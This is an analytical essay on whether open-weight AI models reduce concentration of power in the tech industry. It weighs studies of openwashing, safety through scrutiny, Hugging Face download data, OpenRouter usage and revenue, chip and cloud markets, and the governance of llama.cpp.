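Lee and colleagues conclude that critics should use the term openwashing more precisely, because an incomplete release can be useful without misleading the people who use it. This argument applies well to experts but less well to journalists. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that journalists mostly repeated Meta's claim that Llama was open source.

The study cannot show how common each view is, because the researchers chose busy discussions on a forum for people who already like running their own models. It also gives the insufficiency claim some support, since the pragmatists could do without the training data and code largely because they lacked the computing power to use them.

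### Safety through scrutiny

Supporters of open source often say that many eyeballs make all bugs shallow, and Dingemanse and Liesenfeld repeat the saying on their index. Widder and colleagues give the counterexample of Heartbleed, a flaw in the poorly funded OpenSSL code. OpenSSL let a computer test a connection by sending a server a short message to repeat, but the server did not check the message's stated length. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent thousands, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of other data from the server's memory, possibly including passwords.

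The code containing the Heartbleed bug was public for about two years before a Google engineer and a Finnish security company each reported the bug in 2014. Both were paid professionals, which fits the paper's point about paid review. Heartbleed doesn't justify keeping code secret, because closed programs also have serious flaws and outsiders are less likely to find them.

AI models are harder to inspect than OpenSSL, because nobody can spot a mistake by reading billions of weights. Researchers can still learn a lot by experimenting on them, and Lee and colleagues cite work that used open models to expose weaknesses in their safeguards. But researchers often need the training data to trace a fault to its origin. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that only one of the six image generators they audited, Stable Diffusion, was open to this kind of scrutiny. Researchers who examined its underlying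 datasets found legal problems, pornography and misogyny. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suggest that such findings may have made developers of image generators more willing to restrict harmful uses.

Even published data is hard to check because, as Solaiman noted, few tools existed for analyzing datasets of that size. The safety argument is therefore strongest for models like OLMo, provided someone funds the checking. It is considerably weaker for the sixteen releases Mozilla examined.

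### Openness scores and market power

An audit can show whether a developer has earned the label "open source", but not who holds power over AI, because none of the graded features measures control of chips, cloud services or customers. For example, the European Open Source AI Index gives credit for documenting the hardware used in training, but this documentation does not give anyone access to that hardware.

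Models from powerful companies can also score well. Google's T5 passed the Open Source Initiative's trial, and Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, counts Nvidia's Nemotron as truly open source. These releases deserve credit for openness whether they weaken Google and Nvidia or bring them more customers.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse noticed that some small developers had stopped making their own models and were using Meta's or Mistral's instead. They feared that well-funded companies were crowding out groups with higher standards. This is the sort of entrenchment that Widder and colleagues describe, but the auditors did not count the developers or show that they would otherwise have kept making their own models, since the cost of training might have stopped them anyway.

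The insufficiency claim is much less disputed. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) write that openness alone does not guarantee "accountability, equity, or democratic control". Their co-authors include Widder and people from Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative, two of the best-known champions of openness. Widder and colleagues claimed about as much in 2023. Their 2024 claim is stronger, and no openness score can confirm or refute it.

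## Measurements of who builds, runs and profits from open models

In 2023 the dispute over openness and competition rested largely on predictions. LAION argued in *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023) that small and medium-sized firms could build on open models instead of relying on a few large companies. Kapoor and Narayanan opposed a plan to require licenses for developers of the most capable models in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), arguing that only a handful of companies would then build them. They feared a monoculture, in which thousands of apps share one model's security flaws and employers using that model all reject the same job applicants.

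Widder and colleagues replied that the monoculture already existed, and that wide use of a few open models would recreate it. They also said that LAION's small firms would be fine-tuning models that large companies had designed, usually on large companies' computers. Researchers have since measured parts of this, but each part requires different data.

### Whose models people download

Most developers of open-weight models publish them on Hugging Face. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed the site's records of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. To estimate real use, they also left out downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody needs.

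Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads of open models before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. Among the most downloaded models, the share from companies in general also fell.

| Type of developer | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69% | 45% | 42% | 37% |
| Individuals | 17% | 34% | 40% | 39% |
| Online communities | 0% | 8% | 4% | 10% |
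| Universities and nonprofits | 14% | 13% | 15% | 15% |

Many of the individuals and communities were repackaging other developers' models, so these figures may favor LAION less than they appear to. The most downloaded developer of the final year, lmstudio-community, specializes in compressing other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. Longpre and colleagues therefore also tried crediting each download to the maker of the original model. By that count, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 still rose from about 20% to more than half. However, the researchers traced the origins of only the most popular models, so some downloads of corporate models are probably still credited to volunteers.

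Most of these models are also very small. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters (individual weights), while Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion. Many sort text or generate pictures and do not compete with ChatGPT. Widder and colleagues limited their argument to large systems, so it can hold even if there is a lot of dispersal among small ones.

### The rise of Chinese developers

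Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Chinese organizations had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together accounted for about 14%. Longpre and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of market shares. Four equal competitors would score 0.25 and a monopoly 1. The index fell sharply from 2022 to 2024, then began to rise in 2025 as a few Chinese developers pulled ahead.

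Chinese companies have since pulled further ahead among large models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build OLMo, lists ten key open-weight releases from January 2025 to October 2026. Five Chinese companies made nine of them, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Alibaba is a giant with its own cloud business, so its success moves power from one large company to another. DeepSeek and Moonshot are newer, and they have given American companies serious competition. That makes it harder to maintain the 2023 claim by Widder and colleagues that 'open' AI alone did not pose "a significant challenge to the concentration of power in the tech industry". Still, all three companies trained their models with their own money and chips. Publishing the weights probably helped them find users abroad, but it did not give a small firm in Europe the money or chips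 to train its own model.

People can overstate how much it costs to train a capable model. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a model like Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, would cost less than $1 million to train. Falcon's developers used 384 chips for 60 days, which would cost about $0.8 million at the lowest rental price Kapoor and Narayanan quote and $2.3 million at the highest. Kapoor and Narayanan also expected the cost of reaching any given level of ability to keep falling. Many organizations can therefore probably build models as good as last year's, but the leading developers keep spending more to stay ahead.

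### Capability and price

The best closed models are not very far ahead of the best open ones. Mozilla compared models on September 1, 2026, using an index that combines many tests. Closed models took the top four places and open-weight models the next four. The best open model scored three points below the leader and cost 60% as much. Mozilla also used data on how long a task each model can complete to estimate that open models are about 4.4 months behind, close to the four months estimated by the research group Epoch AI. These comparisons go out of date quickly because every major release changes the gap.

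The average also hides large differences between tasks. Kimi K3 led a ranking for building websites and nearly tied with OpenAI's Sol on command-line tasks. It trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work, so judges would be expected to prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Many of these results come from the companies that sell the models.

A four-month lag matters little to customers who want a cheap substitute for last spring's best model, but it means closed developers can keep charging more to customers who will pay for the best available.

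The price of the cheapest model with roughly GPT-4's abilities fell by a factor of about 60 over 45 months. Open models surely contributed, but closed developers were cutting their costs too, and nobody can observe what prices would have been without open competitors. DeepSeek then raised its output price by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August 2026. Its customers can switch to other providers, because DeepSeek's permissive license lets other companies run the same models and charge less.

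### Use and revenue

Download counts are a poor measure of use, because a company might download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a hobbyist might download twenty and rarely use them. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, instead studied OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. From May to September 2025, closed models processed close to 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and received nearly 96% of the revenue, according to MIT Sloan. Closed models therefore earned, on average, about six times as much per token as open ones.

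Nagle and Yue found that, at release, open models achieved about 90% of closed models' performance and cost 87% less to run. According to Conffab's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, they estimated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models wherever it made sense. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) attributes customers' reluctance to lock-in, since moving software built around one company's model is costly and risky.

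The pattern on OpenRouter had reversed by the following summer. In June 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz found that open-weight models processed 69% of the tokens he could classify. According to Mozilla, eight of the top ten models by token volume in August were open-weight, and Chinese developers had made seven of those eight. But if closed models still earned six times as much per token in June, they would have collected about 73% of the revenue from 31% of the tokens.

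OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, and its customers are unusual. Nagle himself said it attracts people who are willing to use open models, because it is designed to make switching easy. Longpre and colleagues considered using its data but decided against it.

In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers handle about 88% of American enterprises' API use. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, and he presents the figure as a reason to support such models. It also suggests that years of open releases had done little to weaken the leading companies' dominance of this market. But businesses that run open models on their own machines don't need an API provider, so the estimate probably understates enterprises' use of open models.

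Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to end up in a finished product or service. Mozilla blames a lack of good tools. The developers' most common complaint, however, was the cost of infrastructure or compute, which 27% mentioned, compared with 17% who said the models were not good enough.

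### Chips, clouds and the cost of running a model

Compute is a common complaint because the largest models don't fit on a single chip. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte, so a model with 1 trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes. Holding the weights alone takes at least seven high-end chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and each conversation needs additional working memory.

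Renting seven Nvidia A100 chips, which come in an 80-gigabyte version, would cost roughly $88,000 to $251,000 a year at the 2023 rates that Kapoor and Narayanan quote. A busy online service can spread this cost over thousands of customers, but a small clinic would pay for chips that sit idle most of the day. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, which saves a lot of calculation, but the rest must still be in memory.

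An 8-billion-parameter model compressed in the same way takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. Models that run on less hardware are less capable, though. On Mozilla's index, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below.

The companies that supply the larger machines face little competition. Nvidia takes 80 to 90% of AI chip revenue, AMD about 7% and Intel 1.5%, according to figures that Lee, Li and Widder (2026) cite in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*. According to Brookings, three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. The chip figures leave out chips that companies make for their own use, and the cloud figure covers all cloud computing, so neither measures control of AI compute exactly.

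Open weights may make chip and cloud suppliers richer. If any company can host a model, hosts have to compete on price, and the developer earns nothing from them unless its license says otherwise. The hosts still have to pay for chips. Cheaper models can also increase demand, and each extra request needs computing power. These suppliers therefore have good reason to want free models, much as IBM did to want a free operating system.

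According to Lambert, the licenses for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require hosting services above a $20 million threshold to negotiate a separate agreement. This suggests that both companies think hosts would otherwise keep too much of the value. No one has yet measured how profits are split among developers, hosts and chipmakers, so the argument is plausible but unproven.

### Who controls the software for running models at home

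People who run a small model on their own computer avoid the cloud. Many of them use llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov began in March 2023 so that Meta's LLaMA would run on ordinary processors. Lee, Li and Widder examined the 7,681 changes that its maintainers had accepted by March 2026, along with company statements and developers' discussions. They sorted the changes by the part of the program affected and, where possible, by the contributor's employer.

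Individuals made about 65% of the accepted changes in the earliest months but about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. Chipmakers did a lot of work to make the program run well on their products. Model developers did much less. Across 69 families of models, the median developer contributed nothing to the code that runs its own models, and volunteers and the core team wrote most of that code.

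Nvidia's engineers contributed little to the part of llama.cpp written for Nvidia's own software, because others were already maintaining it. They concentrated on the part written for Vulkan, an alternative that works with many companies' chips, and by 2026 they were making about half of the changes to it. One change added a feature that works only on Nvidia hardware, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for other hardware could follow.

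In February 2026 Hugging Face hired Gerganov and the core team. The program kept its open source license. But Hugging Face now hosts most of the models, employs the maintainers of a leading program for running them, and helped write the tools that convert models from one form to the other. Lee, Li and Widder conclude that local AI lets more people run models while control over compatibility and default settings becomes more concentrated.

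The study's evidence of influence is good, but its evidence of harm is thinner. Counting accepted changes shows who did the work but not who made the decisions, and the study does not show Hugging Face or Nvidia shutting anyone out. If Hugging Face neglected llama.cpp or favored its own website too heavily, other programmers could legally copy the code and continue the project without the company, though they would have to find people to maintain it. Open code also gave Nvidia's rivals an opening that they lacked in the cloud. The study found that AMD, Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and Huawei all had a place in llama.cpp, though they have little or no share of the cloud market for AI chips.

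### Supporters' replies and the case for public compute

Some supporters of openness accept most of the criticism. Open Future calls this the "paradox of open", because openness can both challenge concentrated power and help to create it. It approvingly quotes Luis Villa, who wrote in a review that "open" is "not a magic bullet to the heart of power". The group still held this view in *AI and the Commons* (2024), after a discussion with Widder, West and Whittaker.

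Mia Lykou Lund, an intern at the Open Source Initiative, was less comfortable with the paper. She argued in *Preserving Open Values in artificial intelligence* that open source never promised democracy, and that people have always built on one another's work. She thinks the problem is political, because large companies keep so much of the resulting wealth. Widder and colleagues would probably agree with much of this. She also warned against abandoning openness, which they did not argue for, but her question about what standard would replace it is fair.

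Others think open models are already weakening the leading companies. Mozilla says open models have "caught up" on capability and price, and Kostanyan argues that openness preserves competition among model developers, chipmakers and cloud companies. The evidence is strongest for models, where customers now have cheap alternatives that did not exist in 2023, and much weaker for chips and clouds. Software for running models locally, such as llama.cpp, gives other chipmakers a chance, but Nvidia still dominates the market.

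Open Future's proposals for public compute and data commons directly address the shortage of resources, and the commons would have rules to protect the people who created the material. LAION, one of the main targets of "Open (For Business)", took a position close to that of its critics on public resources. It petitioned the EU for a publicly funded research center that could build large models, and it asked for public supercomputers in the same letter that opposed strict rules for open models.

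Two projects show that developers can train models without renting their main computing power from a large cloud company. BigScience trained BLOOM on the French government's supercomputer, and a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public machines. But training a model does not guarantee that many people will use it, and BigScience is not among the ten most downloaded developers in Longpre and colleagues' data.

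Public funding doesn't always make AI projects independent of large companies. According to Widder and colleagues, governments usually provide public computing through contracts with the large cloud companies. Even a government that owns its supercomputer has to buy the chips from a supplier. Lee, Li and Widder add that software needs steady funding too. Private investors helped Gerganov start a company around llama.cpp, but the company never became an institution that could support the work indefinitely, and joining Hugging Face was the easiest way to continue. Lee, Li and Widder propose that governments pay to maintain such programs, as the US National Science Foundation already does for some other open source software.
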